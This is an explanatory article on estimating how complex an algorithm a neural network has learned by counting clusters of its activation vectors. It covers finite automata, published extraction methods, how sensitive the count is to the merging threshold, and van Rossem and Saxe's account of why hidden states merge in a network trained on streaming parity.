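# Counting the internal states of a neural network: method, threshold sensitivity and what the count shows about the learned algorithm

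## What does it mean to count a network's internal states?

State counting estimates how complicated a procedure a neural network has learned. A researcher feeds the network many inputs and records, for each one, the list of numbers that a chosen part of the network produces. The researcher then groups nearly identical lists into a single internal state and counts the states. The method grew out of work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, and its idea of a state comes from the finite automaton, one of the simplest abstract machines in computer science. A small count suggests that the network has learned a compact rule, while a count close to the number of inputs suggests that it has stored each case separately. Both interpretations depend on how similar two lists must be to count as the same state.

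### A task that needs two states

The streaming parity task is a simple example, which *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses to study how a network learns an algorithm. The network receives a sequence of zeros and ones of any length and must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It could solve the task by storing the whole sequence or keeping a running total, but it only needs to remember whether the total is currently even or odd.

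A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can do that. It starts in Even, and it outputs 0 in Even and 1 in Odd. It stays in the same state when it reads a 0 and switches to the other when it reads a 1. It runs as follows on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Symbol read | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Even | 0 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 |
| 0 | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | Even | 0 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 |

The sequence contains three ones, so the final output is correct. The machine keeps no record of how it reached Odd. The single symbol 1 would also have left it in Odd, and it would process any further input the same way after either sequence.

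This is a finite automaton. In general, such a machine has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a starting state, a transition function δ that gives one next state for each pair of state and symbol, and an output for each state. Textbooks often restrict the output to yes or no and list the states that output yes, which they call "accepting" states. For parity, Odd is the only accepting state.

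### From labelled states to vectors

A recurrent network has the same outline. At each step it combines what it carried over from the previous step with the new symbol:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol, yₜ is the output and hₜ is the hidden state, which is the activation vector that the network carries forward. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a chosen part of a network produces for one input. The function f corresponds to the automaton's δ, and g corresponds to its output rule. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network had 100 hidden units, so its hidden state was a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. Its function f multiplied the old hidden state and the new symbol by learned weights, added a constant to each entry and set negative results to zero.

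According to *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the difference is that a recurrent network has a continuous state space with a notion of distance. Two hidden states can be close together or far apart, while Even and Odd are just labels with no distance defined between them.

Ordinary training does not impose labels. It adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and the sequences 1 and 1011 can produce different vectors as long as g turns both into something near 1. There are 2,046 sequences of zeros and ones with between one and ten symbols, and a network could solve parity on all of them while giving each its own vector, with nothing to mark which vectors mean "odd".

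Merging two of those points is plainly justified in one case, when two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden state. Because f is a fixed function, feeding in the same symbols after either sequence will then always produce the same hidden states. But real-valued vectors are unlikely to match exactly, so in practice researchers merge vectors that lie within a small distance of each other, called the merging threshold. This approximation is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that merged points will stay together, since two points that differ slightly may drift apart as more symbols arrive.

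Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, fit this picture less well. A transformer keeps an activation vector for every position in the sequence, and its attention layers move information between positions. It has no single hidden state that a fixed function updates with each symbol. For each position, an attention layer scores the positions it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The table of weights for one input, with a row for each position, is the attention pattern. Written as a single list, this table is an activation vector, so one can count distinct attention patterns just as one counts distinct hidden-layer vectors. But transformers have no obvious counterpart to δ, and van Rossem and Saxe accept that the automaton reading applies less clearly to them. A state count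 for a transformer therefore gives the number of groups but not the transitions between them.

### When two sequences can share a state

Automata theory has an exact rule for how many states a task requires, and the rule refers only to the task, with no mention of any network. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives it in its usual form, the Nerode relation. Write L for the set of sequences whose correct output is 1, and wz for the sequence w followed by the sequence z. Then

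w ≡ v if and only if, for every continuation z, wz is in L exactly when vz is in L.

Two sequences are equivalent, and form an agreeing pair, if their correct outputs match now and after adding any same continuation to both. For parity, 1 and 1011 are an agreeing pair because both contain an odd number of ones, and any continuation adds the same number of ones to each. The sequences 1 and 11 are not an agreeing pair because their parities already differ.

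Parity is a slightly misleading example because the current output identifies the state, which is not usually true. Another task, one of seven small benchmarks known as the Tomita grammars, is to accept any sequence that does not contain three zeros in a row. The sequences 0 and 1 are both accepted, but adding two zeros to each gives 000, which is rejected, and 100, which is accepted. So 0 and 1 need different states even though their current outputs agree. The task has four classes of sequence: acceptable sequences that end in no zeros, in one zero or in two zeros, and sequences that already contain three zeros in a row.

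An automaton that solves a task needs at least one state for each class. If two inequivalent sequences led to the same state, the automaton would give them the same output after the continuation that separates them, and one output would be wrong. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton for the task exists exactly when the number of classes is finite. In that case there is a single smallest automaton, called the minimal automaton, with one state per class. It has two states for parity and four for the three-zeros task.

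The prefix tree is the opposite extreme, with a separate state for every input sequence seen. Each state branches into one new state per symbol, and branches never rejoin. For sequences of zeros and ones up to length n, the tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 states including the start, or 2,047 when n is 10.

Some automata fall between these two: they are correct but have more states than they need. Suppose a parity machine tracks the last symbol as well as the parity. It has four states (even after a 0, even after a 1, odd after a 0, odd after a 1) and always gives the right output. But the two even states produce the same outputs for every future input, as do the two odd states, so keeping them separate is redundant. Standard minimisation algorithms merge such states without changing any output, which here gives the two-state machine.

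### Why the count looks like a measure of complexity

A network that has learned parity by memorising has to distinguish every training sequence from every other, and its states form the prefix tree of those sequences. The number of states roughly doubles with each extra symbol of sequence length. A network that has found the rule can use just two states at any length. The count therefore seems to separate the two cases by a wide margin, without testing the network on new sequences.

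How the states connect matters as well as how many there are. A prefix tree has no transitions out of its leaves, so when a sequence is longer than any in the data, the tree has no next state for it and the memorised cases don't determine the output. In a finite automaton without dead ends, every transition leads to an existing state, so the automaton gives a definite answer for sequences of any length. When van Rossem and Saxe tracked their parity network through training, its automaton first grew into a full tree and then shrank. As it shrank, the network began to answer correctly on much longer sequences.

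The count can be misleading. Even an untrained network has few states if its weights are very small, because its activations all lie close together. A raw count also includes redundant states, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different counts.

### The assumption that hidden states cluster

Counting states assumes that a trained network's activation vectors fall into groups. If they were spread evenly through the space, any division into states would be the researcher's invention. The clustering hypothesis is that the vectors do fall into groups, and that these groups correspond to the states of an automaton for the task.

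Marvin Minsky devoted a chapter of a 1967 textbook to neural networks as automata, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. At the end of the 1980s, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland reported evidence about clusters in trained networks in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small grammar, which can be drawn as a handful of nodes joined by lettered arrows. When tested on 70,000 random strings, the network accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected the rest. A cluster analysis grouped its activation vectors by grammar node, much as the hypothesis would predict.

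The same analysis showed that the vectors inside each cluster split again according to the path that had led to the node, a distinction that a minimal automaton would discard. Such small differences are not always noise. In a second experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues capped the strings at eight letters, so that the right prediction sometimes depended on how many letters had come before, and a network with 15 hidden units used small differences of this kind to predict correctly. The size of a gap between two vectors is therefore not enough to determine whether it matters, because that also depends on the task.

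Extraction of whole automata followed almost at once. The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the field as active since the early 1990s. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated one method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Giles, Miller and colleagues demonstrated another in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and stated the hypothesis that during training the network begins to divide its state space into fairly well-separated regions, which represent the states of some automaton. The group's best-known paper is *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992).

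Their test on an unknown grammar is still a good argument for the approach. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and kept it hidden from the researchers, who trained networks on 1,000 of its labelled strings. They then divided the hidden space into boxes at several resolutions, extracted an automaton at each and minimised it. One ten-state machine kept recurring across resolutions and networks, so they chose it as their guess, and it was correct. The trained networks themselves still made mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings up to length 15, whereas the extracted automaton made none. This is consistent with the clusters being real and the scatter within them being error. But the other resolutions gave minimised automata that were all different and mostly very large, and the researchers could not have identified the correct machine from a single resolution alone.

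Kolen raised the main theoretical objection in 1994. A recurrent network is a dynamical system, in which nearby starting points can separate exponentially fast. Two vectors in one cluster may then end up in different clusters after identical inputs, and the extracted machine's transitions will seem random even though the network is deterministic. Omlin and Giles (1996) lend the objection some support in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they attribute the decline of trained networks on long strings to instability in how the networks represent the learned states. Wang and colleagues answered Kolen with experiments on all seven Tomita grammars, in which the network's initial hidden state made very little difference to the extracted automaton. This is reassuring for tasks of that size, whose minimal automata have between three and six states.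 It addresses the objection less directly, because varying the initial state doesn't quite test whether two neighbouring vectors stay close over a long sequence.

Clusters can also be too coarse. Michalenko and colleagues trained networks on about 500 randomly generated languages and tried to decode the minimal automaton's current state from each hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata grew. The fit improved when they merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". A network that truly merges inequivalent sequences must make an error on some continuation, so a count below the minimum is a sign of error. Given these results and the path effects from the 1980s, the groups in a trained network can be finer or coarser than the minimal automaton's states, and the clustering hypothesis is best treated as an approximation whose quality varies from one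 network to the next.

Most of the early researchers extracted an automaton to get a readable version of what the network had learned, and the state count was a by-product. Giles and colleagues plotted the count against training time for the three-zeros task. It started small, rose, and then fell as the network learned the grammar. Dividing the space more finely gave more states before minimisation, but once the network had learned the task, the minimised count settled at four for every resolution they plotted. Researchers in the 2020s have returned to that curve as a subject in its own right. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and used the rise and fall of the count as evidence about when and why an algorithm forms.

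## How are the states counted?

Each point on such a curve is a count of groups among thousands of activation vectors. A researcher calculates it in seven steps: choose the inputs, record the activations, normalise them, project them onto fewer dimensions, measure the distance between every pair, merge the vectors that lie closer than the merging threshold, and count the groups. Some methods skip normalisation or projection. Each step can change the result, and the merging step has an ambiguity that is easy to miss.

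### Inputs and activations

The choice of inputs limits the count, because there can't be more groups than vectors. "All possible states" therefore means one state per input. Van Rossem and Saxe ran their parity network on its complete training set, so the count could not exceed 2,046, or 2,047 with the starting state. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead drew a fresh sample of ten-symbol strings. Each string was equally likely to be a random string or a member of the language, and they recorded a vector for every prefix. Their main comparison used 300 strings, which have at most 1,111 different prefixes, including the empty one.

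The test inputs also determine which states appear. Suppose a network has learned to reject strings with three zeros in a row, a task that needs four states. If the test strings never contain two adjacent zeros, the network visits only two of them. Adding inputs usually reveals more states, but it can also lower the count, because a new vector may fall between two groups and connect them.

Van Rossem and Saxe trained their transformer on subtraction modulo 96, where the answer is the remainder after division by 96. There are 9,216 ordered pairs of numbers, and they set aside 60% of them for validation. They don't say which examples they included in the count. The maximum possible count is about 3,700 if they used only the training examples, about 5,500 if they used only the validation examples, and 9,216 if they used both.

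The natural vector to record from a recurrent network is the hidden state after the last symbol. Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every time step of every string, so the vector for a short prefix appears once for each string that begins with it. These repeats do not affect methods that merge vectors by distance, since identical vectors merge at any threshold, but they cause methods that average vectors, such as k-means, to give more weight to the prefixes that occur most often.

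A transformer has more parts in which states can be counted. Van Rossem and Saxe counted them in the hidden layer, the attention matrix, the keys and the values. Keys and values are intermediate vectors in an attention layer. Keys help determine how much weight each position receives, and values carry the information that the layer passes on. The four counts developed differently during training, so a transformer has a separate state count for each part that a researcher measures.

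### Normalisation and projection

A transformer's normalisation layer rescales each vector separately. In its common form, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) are about 34 apart, but the first two steps turn both into roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so after normalisation they merge at any threshold.

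Van Rossem and Saxe used the transformer's hidden activations after the normalisation layer, as earlier work on extracting automata from transformers had suggested. This is reasonable if the rest of the network receives only the normalised vector, because differences in the vector's overall size before normalisation can't affect the output. It is harder to justify when the unnormalised vector is also passed forward, as in many transformers. The parity network has no normalisation layer, so differences in the overall size of its activations count in full.

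Projection comes next. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, keeps a chosen number of them and discards the rest. This makes the distance calculation cheaper and can remove noise, but it also changes the distances. If P is the projection onto the directions that PCA keeps, and I is the identity (which leaves a vector unchanged), then for any two vectors x and y

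‖x − y‖² = ‖P(x − y)‖² + ‖(I − P)(x − y)‖².

The left side is the original squared distance. The right side adds the part that survives the projection to the part that PCA discards. Neither part can be negative, so projection can bring two vectors closer together but can't push them apart. It preserves every distance only if the discarded part is zero for every pair, meaning the vectors don't vary along the discarded directions.

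With a threshold of 0.3, the four vectors (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (10, 0) and (10, 0.5) count as four states, because no two of them are closer than 0.5. Almost all the variation lies along the first coordinate, so PCA with one direction keeps only that coordinate. The vectors become 0, 0, 10 and 10, which leaves two states.

This loses important information if the network uses the second coordinate. PCA can't detect that use, because it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by how much they affect the output. Small differences, like those the network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used to track its place in a string, are the most likely to disappear in a projection. If a researcher also refits PCA at each checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the discarded share can vary over training, so part of any change in the count may come from the projection.

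### Measuring distance

N vectors give N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The 2,046 parity sequences give 2,092,035 pairs, and the full set of 9,216 subtraction problems gives more than 42 million.

The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. Small differences add up, so two vectors of 100 entries that differ by 0.01 in every entry are 0.1 apart.

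Merrill and Tsilivis used cosine similarity instead, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two hidden states can merge only if their cosine similarity is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. The two measures are closely related, because for vectors of length one

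‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, y)).

The cosine rule is equivalent to scaling every vector to length one and then applying a Euclidean rule with threshold √(2κ). At the usual setting of κ = 0.01, that threshold is about 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees.

On unscaled vectors, each rule can merge a pair that the other keeps separate. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart but have a cosine similarity of 1, so the cosine rule with κ = 0.01 merges them and a Euclidean threshold of 1 does not. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) are 0.2 apart but have a similarity of about 0.981, below the 0.99 that the cosine rule requires, so only the Euclidean rule merges them.

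### Merging six points on a line

To illustrate how the threshold works, suppose a researcher merges six one-number vectors (0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3) by single linkage. Two vectors share a state if a chain of steps, each shorter than the threshold ε, connects them.

| Threshold ε | Groups | State count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | each point alone | 6 |
| 0.15 | {0, 0.1, 0.2}, {5.0, 5.1}, {5.3} | 3 |
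| 0.3 | {0, 0.1, 0.2}, {5.0, 5.1, 5.3} | 2 |
| 5 | all six points together | 1 |

The gaps between neighbouring points are 0.1, 0.1, 4.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Single linkage separates the points wherever a gap is at least ε, so the count is one more than the number of such gaps. The count changes only when ε passes the size of a gap. It is three only when ε is above 0.1 and at most 0.2, and two when ε is above 0.2 and at most 4.8.

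The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions, with links in a minimum spanning tree replacing the gaps along a line. This tree is the set of N − 1 links that joins all N points with the least total length. The single-linkage count is one more than the number of links in the tree that are at least ε long, so computing the tree once gives the count for every threshold.

Each group counts as one state, however many vectors it contains. At ε = 0.15, the lone point 5.3 adds as much to the total as the group of three points near zero, so a few stray vectors can inflate the count.

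### Closeness does not carry over

If three points lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the threshold ε is 1, the middle point is within the threshold of both others, but the outer two are not within the threshold of each other. "Closer than ε" is therefore not transitive, and a further rule is needed to decide whether 0 and 1.6 belong to the same state.

Single linkage puts all three in one state, because 0.8 links the other two. Another common method is to go through the vectors in order and keep the first vector in each state as its representative. Each new vector joins a state if it lies within ε of that state's representative, and otherwise starts a new one. If 0 comes first, 0.8 can join its state but 1.6 can't, so there are two states. If 0.8 comes first, both other points join it and there is one. Of the six possible orders, two give one state and four give two. If each state is instead represented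 by the average of its members, every order gives two states, because 0 and 0.8 average to 0.4, which is too far from 1.6, and 0.8 and 1.6 average to 1.2, which is too far from 0.

With longer chains, the rules' results can differ much more. Suppose 101 points lie 0.1 apart between 0 and 10, and ε is 0.15. Single linkage gives one state 10 units wide, about 67 times the threshold. Fixed representatives give between 34 and 51 states, depending on the order in which the points are processed.

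Van Rossem and Saxe define their set of states by a formula that leaves this open. If X is the set of input sequences and q_x is the hidden state after sequence x, the set of states is

Q = {q_x | x ∈ X} / (q ∼ q′ ⇔ ‖q − q′‖ < ε).

The slash stands for a quotient, which sorts a set into groups of equivalent members. This requires a transitive relation, and closeness is transitive only for some sets of vectors. The usual mathematical fix is to treat two vectors as equivalent whenever a chain of close pairs connects them, which gives single linkage. That is a natural reading of the formula, but the paper links to public code without naming the merging rule. It says only that pairs below a threshold were merged for the transformer count, which would also fit a procedure with representatives.

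If every distance within a group is below ε and every distance between groups is at least ε, closeness is transitive. Single linkage and comparison with group representatives then give the same count, whatever order the states are processed in. Hidden states that have almost completely merged should meet this condition at a strict threshold. The two methods are more likely to give different counts while groups are still forming or breaking up, and those periods matter most in a curve of state count against training time.

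Merrill and Tsilivis start from the prefix tree and merge pairs of states one at a time, and each merged state keeps the vector of whichever state survives. They acknowledge that the result can depend on the order of merging, but expect this not to cause problems in practice as long as κ is "sufficiently high". In their formula, though, a high κ lets less similar states merge, so they probably mean that the required similarity should be high.

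They also require the two states to have the same output, so if the network accepts some strings and rejects others, at least two states remain however large κ is. When they raised κ to 0.5 for the language of repeated ab, the extracted automaton accepted only the empty string, but it still had two states. The check compares outputs only at the current point in each sequence. In the three-zeros task, for instance, it would not keep 0 and 1 apart, although they need different states.

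### Counting before or after minimisation

A researcher can report the number of groups, but this raw count includes any redundant states. Alternatively, the researcher can add the transitions, minimise the resulting automaton and count the states that remain.

Vectors in the same group may lead to different groups after the same symbol, so adding transitions requires a rule for which ones to keep. Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent transition. Merrill and Tsilivis keep every transition of the states they merge, which can produce a non-deterministic automaton, where a state can have several possible next states for the same symbol. An equivalent deterministic automaton always exists, but it can have exponentially more states.

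Minimisation then merges the redundant states, but it can't separate two groups that were wrongly combined into one state earlier.

The minimised count depends on the function that the automaton computes, while the raw count also reflects how the network's activations are arranged. An automaton that solves parity always has a minimised count of two. Van Rossem and Saxe plot raw counts to follow merging, so their curves can still show many more than two states for a network that has solved parity.

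### Grids and k-means

Older methods avoid the problem of chains by dividing the space. The grid method of Giles and colleagues splits each hidden unit's range into a fixed number of bins and treats two vectors as the same state if each pair of corresponding entries falls into the same bin. Wang and colleagues give an example with two bins per unit and a boundary at 0.5, where the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the code (1, 0, 0).

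Being in the same cell is a transitive relation, so the order of the vectors doesn't affect the count. But the boundaries are arbitrary. With a boundary at 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different cells, while 0.51 and 0.99 share one. For the six points on the line, cells of width 1 with edges at the whole numbers give two states. Moving every edge up by 0.15 gives four, because it separates 0.1 from 0.2 and 5.1 from 5.3.

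Wang and colleagues point out that grids also scale badly, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With two bins per unit, three units give 8 cells and 100 units give about 10³⁰. The network can visit no more cells than there are inputs, so the count stays manageable. But with so many cells, vectors that differ slightly near a few boundaries can easily fall into different cells.

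K-means clustering handles a large number of units more easily. The researcher chooses a number K, and the algorithm places K centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. This method needs no distance threshold, but the raw count is simply the K that the researcher chose, so only the minimised count can be informative about the network.

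K still has to be large enough to separate groups of hidden states from which the same symbol leads to different places. Otherwise, k-means may put them in one cluster, and the extracted transitions will then look random, the symptom Kolen described. Wang and colleagues tested for this with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the clusters are. In the case they plot, separation was much worse and more variable for K below 6. Larger values brought little further improvement and required more computation.

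Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, used the same sequence of k-means, frequent transitions and minimisation to build automata that they could use to check networks for errors. Merrill and Tsilivis also ran a k-means baseline with K set to 20, well above the number of states their test languages require. They found by manual inspection that the results weren't particularly sensitive to K, which is expected if minimisation removes the surplus clusters.

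### The published recipes compared

| Recipe | Vectors compared | Two vectors can share a state if | Setting | Treatment of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rossem and Saxe, recurrent network | hidden states with 100 entries | their Euclidean distance is below ε | ε = 0.01 × representational standard deviation | not stated |
| Van Rossem and Saxe, transformer | hidden activations after normalisation, PCA to 512 dimensions | their distance is below ε | ε = 1.25 × largest distance at the start of training | not stated |
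| Merrill and Tsilivis | hidden states with 100 entries | their cosine similarity is above 1 − κ and their outputs match | κ = 0.01 | merged state keeps one vector, so order can matter |
| Grid (Giles and colleagues) | hidden states | every entry falls into the same bin | number of bins per unit | none arise |
| K-means (Wang and colleagues) | hidden states | they have the same nearest centre | number of clusters K | none arise |

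Van Rossem and Saxe's paper sets the threshold differently for recurrent networks and transformers. The recurrent cutoff is a small fraction of the spread of the vectors, so only nearly coincident vectors merge directly. The transformer cutoff is larger than the greatest distance between any two vectors at the start of training, so the initial count must be one whatever the network. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this choice by saying that states should be close together at initialisation, but it makes the starting count an assumption of the method rather than a finding. It also means that the counts on the recurrent and transformer curves can't be compared directly.

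For the transformer, the paper doesn't give the width of the vectors before PCA. If they had 512 entries or fewer, PCA discarded nothing and at most rotated the data, which leaves every distance unchanged. If they were longer, PCA may have discarded some variation, and the paper doesn't report how much. It also doesn't specify whether each vector came from a single position in the sequence or joined several positions.

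The attention count is even less clear, because the paper says only that the procedure was similar to the one for the hidden layer. Since it describes the result as a merging of attention patterns, the procedure probably compared tables of attention weights, but it could also have compared the scores before their conversion into weights. Many transformers compute several such tables in parallel, and a researcher can compare them separately or join them into one list. PCA to 512 dimensions can't have worked the same way on a single table, because a subtraction problem fills only a handful of positions, and five positions, for example, would give just 25 entries. The paper also doesn't say whether the attention count had its own threshold, based on the largest initial distance between attention vectors.

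The size of the cutoff for the recurrent network is unclear because "representational standard deviation" could mean either the typical variation of a single entry or the typical distance of a whole vector from the average vector. With 100 entries per vector, the second is about ten times the first, so the cutoff would differ by the same factor.

It is also unclear whether the threshold changed during training. In describing their method, van Rossem and Saxe tie it to the standard deviation, which changes as the network learns, but in an appendix they call it a fixed constant. There they also check whether states merged merely because all the vectors had moved closer together, and find that the average distance between the vectors never fell. This check makes most sense for a fixed threshold, because one that shrank as the vectors moved together would already have allowed for the contraction.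 If they instead recalculated the threshold at each epoch, it would have grown as the vectors spread out, and two hidden states could have merged without moving closer together.

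## What do the counts show in recurrent networks, and why do states merge?

In the parity experiment, the state count starts low, rises to the full prefix tree of 2,047 states and then falls. Van Rossem and Saxe trained their 100-unit network for 1,000 epochs on every sequence of up to ten symbols. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, measured here as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. They added no regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler networks, so nothing in the training objective rewarded a low count or penalised a network that would fail on longer sequences.

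At the start of training, the network gives random outputs and has few states, because its small weights keep the vectors close together. As the network fits the data, the vectors separate until the extracted automaton is the complete tree. States begin to merge at about the time the training error reaches zero and keep merging until every transition leads to an existing state.

The network begins to generalise during this last phase. While the training error falls, the error on longer sequences barely changes, then drops suddenly at every tested length at once. The network was still accurate on sequences of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in its training set. Van Rossem and Saxe call the change a phase transition to "perfect infinite generalization". Tests can support this only up to the lengths tried, so the claim about all lengths depends on the extracted automaton.

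### Which pairs merged

Van Rossem and Saxe found that 103,460 pairs of hidden states had merged by the end of training, and all of them were agreeing pairs. About half of all possible pairs agree in the parity task, so a process that ignored the outputs would have merged many disagreeing pairs too.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the network's output is a linear function of its hidden state, so nearly identical hidden states produce nearly the same output. Once the network gives the correct output for every training sequence, two sequences with different correct outputs can't be in the same tight group. In the parity task, any two sequences with the same current correct output are an agreeing pair. So if a network fits the data and its states are counted with a strict threshold, only agreeing pairs will merge, whatever caused the mergers.

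The fact that so many pairs merged is more informative, because the network could have fitted the data without merging any. Of the 2,047 sequences, including the empty one, 1,024 have an even number of ones and 1,023 have an odd number, which makes 1,046,529 agreeing pairs. If the reported figure comes from one run over all these sequences, about a tenth of the agreeing pairs merged. But the 103,460 mergers are not independent, because a large group of merged vectors contains far more pairs than vectors. For example, two groups of 322 vectors each would contain 103,362 pairs.

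### From a finite automaton to every length

Van Rossem and Saxe argue that once the learned automaton is finite, it must match the task on sequences of every length, provided the training set contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's own automaton. For parity, that number is two.

That condition is too weak. For example, a machine could track both parity and length for ten symbols, then return to its starting state on any eleventh symbol. The training sequences reach all 21 of its states, and it is correct on every one of those sequences. But after eleven symbols it always outputs 0, which is wrong for half of all eleven-symbol sequences.

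State mergers let the network process long sequences correctly without training on them if every ten-symbol sequence w shares a state with some shorter sequence v of the same parity. When another symbol follows w, the network moves to the same state as when that symbol follows v. The network is correct on v plus the symbol, because that sequence has at most ten symbols, and its parity matches that of w plus the symbol. The same reasoning applies to every later symbol, so the network processes long sequences using states it already uses for short ones.

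This also explains why the error drops for all sequence lengths at the same time. Before the last necessary merger, some paths lead out of the known states, and a long sequence is very likely to take one. After that merger, all paths stay within the known states, regardless of their length.

### Two hidden states as movable points

Hidden states in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to merge by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe trace the mergers to continuity. Suppose two sequences have the same correct output, but the network gets only one of them right. Because the output map is continuous, nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. Moving the incorrect sequence's hidden state towards the other one therefore also moves its output towards the correct value. Gradient descent can thus reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

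Their model of this effect includes just two sequences, whose hidden states h₁ and h₂ are already close. In a real network, both vectors depend on the same weights. The model ignores this dependence and lets training move each vector freely, on the grounds that a large enough network can move them almost as freely.

The two sequences have N continuations in the training data, including the empty one. For each continuation i, an output map yᵢ takes a hidden state to the output that the network would give after reading that continuation. The model also treats these maps as free to change, requiring only that they be smooth. Close to the midpoint m between the two hidden states, a smooth map is nearly linear:

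yᵢ(h) ≈ ȳᵢ + Dᵢ(h − m)

Here ȳᵢ is the output at the midpoint, and the matrix Dᵢ determines how strongly the output responds to a change in h. The hidden states differ by d = h₂ − h₁, so their outputs differ by Dᵢd.

For an agreeing pair, the correct output gap is zero after every continuation. Training can remove an unwanted gap Dᵢd by shortening d, which brings the hidden states together, or by flattening the output map along d, so that the two states stay apart but give the same output. Gradient descent does both at once, and the pair merges only if the distance reaches zero before the map becomes flat.

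### The merger condition

A conserved quantity in the model's equations determines the outcome. Let R be the squared distance ‖d‖². Let S be the squared steepness of the output maps along the gap, which is ‖Dᵢd‖² averaged over the continuations and divided by ‖d‖². Then

R − (Nτ_y/τ_h)S

keeps the same value throughout training. The constants 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are effective learning rates, which set how fast training moves the hidden states and changes the output maps. Van Rossem and Saxe call the conserved value A_high, and one can calculate it from the starting values:

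A_high = ‖d(0)‖² − (Nτ_y/τ_h) · ⟨‖Dᵢd(0)‖²⟩ / ‖d(0)‖²

The angle brackets denote an average over the continuations. A_high is negative when the hidden states start close together and the output maps are steep between them, and positive when the states start far apart and the maps are shallow.

For an agreeing pair, training stops when the output gap is zero, so either R or S must be zero. If A_high is negative, S can't be zero, because A_high would then equal the squared distance between the hidden states, which can't be negative. R must therefore be zero, and the hidden states merge. If A_high is positive, S must be zero instead, and the squared distance settles at A_high.

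A second quantity measures how far the correct outputs differ. If t₁ᵢ and t₂ᵢ are the correct outputs of the two sequences after continuation i, then

A_low = √(Nτ_y/τ_h) · √⟨‖t₂ᵢ − t₁ᵢ‖²⟩

This is zero only if the correct outputs match after every continuation in the training data. The final squared distance for any pair is

‖d‖² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²)

and this is zero exactly when A_low = 0 and A_high < 0.

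As an example of what the formula predicts, suppose Nτ_y/τ_h is 1 and two hidden states start 0.1 apart with a squared steepness of 1. If they are an agreeing pair, A_high is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and they merge. If their correct outputs instead differ by 1 after every continuation, A_low is 1 and they move until they are about 0.79 apart. An agreeing pair that starts 2 apart with the same steepness has A_high = 3, so it doesn't merge, and its distance settles at about 1.73.

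With N continuations, each output map receives feedback only from its own continuation, which has a weight of 1/N in the average error, while the hidden states receive feedback from all N. As N increases, the hidden states therefore move faster relative to each output map, and a merger becomes more likely.

### Sequence length, data and initial weights

Van Rossem and Saxe turn the condition on A_high into a prediction about training settings. Let G be the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states at each step, and assume that G is below 1. Two sequences of at least m symbols have then had their difference shrunk m times, so a larger m means that they start closer together. In the same way, a continuation of n symbols shrinks the difference in output n times. Substituting these rough relations into A_high < 0 gives

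C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter sequence and n is the length of the shortest continuation. In this dataset n is 0, because the network gives an output immediately.

Since G is below 1, the right side grows with m, so longer sequences should merge more readily. But longer sequences have fewer continuations in the data, which works against this. Two nine-symbol sequences share three continuations (the empty one, 0 and 1), while two ten-symbol sequences share only the empty one, so N falls by half or more with each extra symbol. A rough calculation from the initial weights suggests that the network shrinks distances to about a tenth or less at each step, which easily outweighs the fall in N.

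The trained network matched this prediction. Van Rossem and Saxe plotted the fraction of agreeing pairs that merged against the length of the shorter sequence in each pair. No pairs merged below a certain length, and many, but not all, merged above it.

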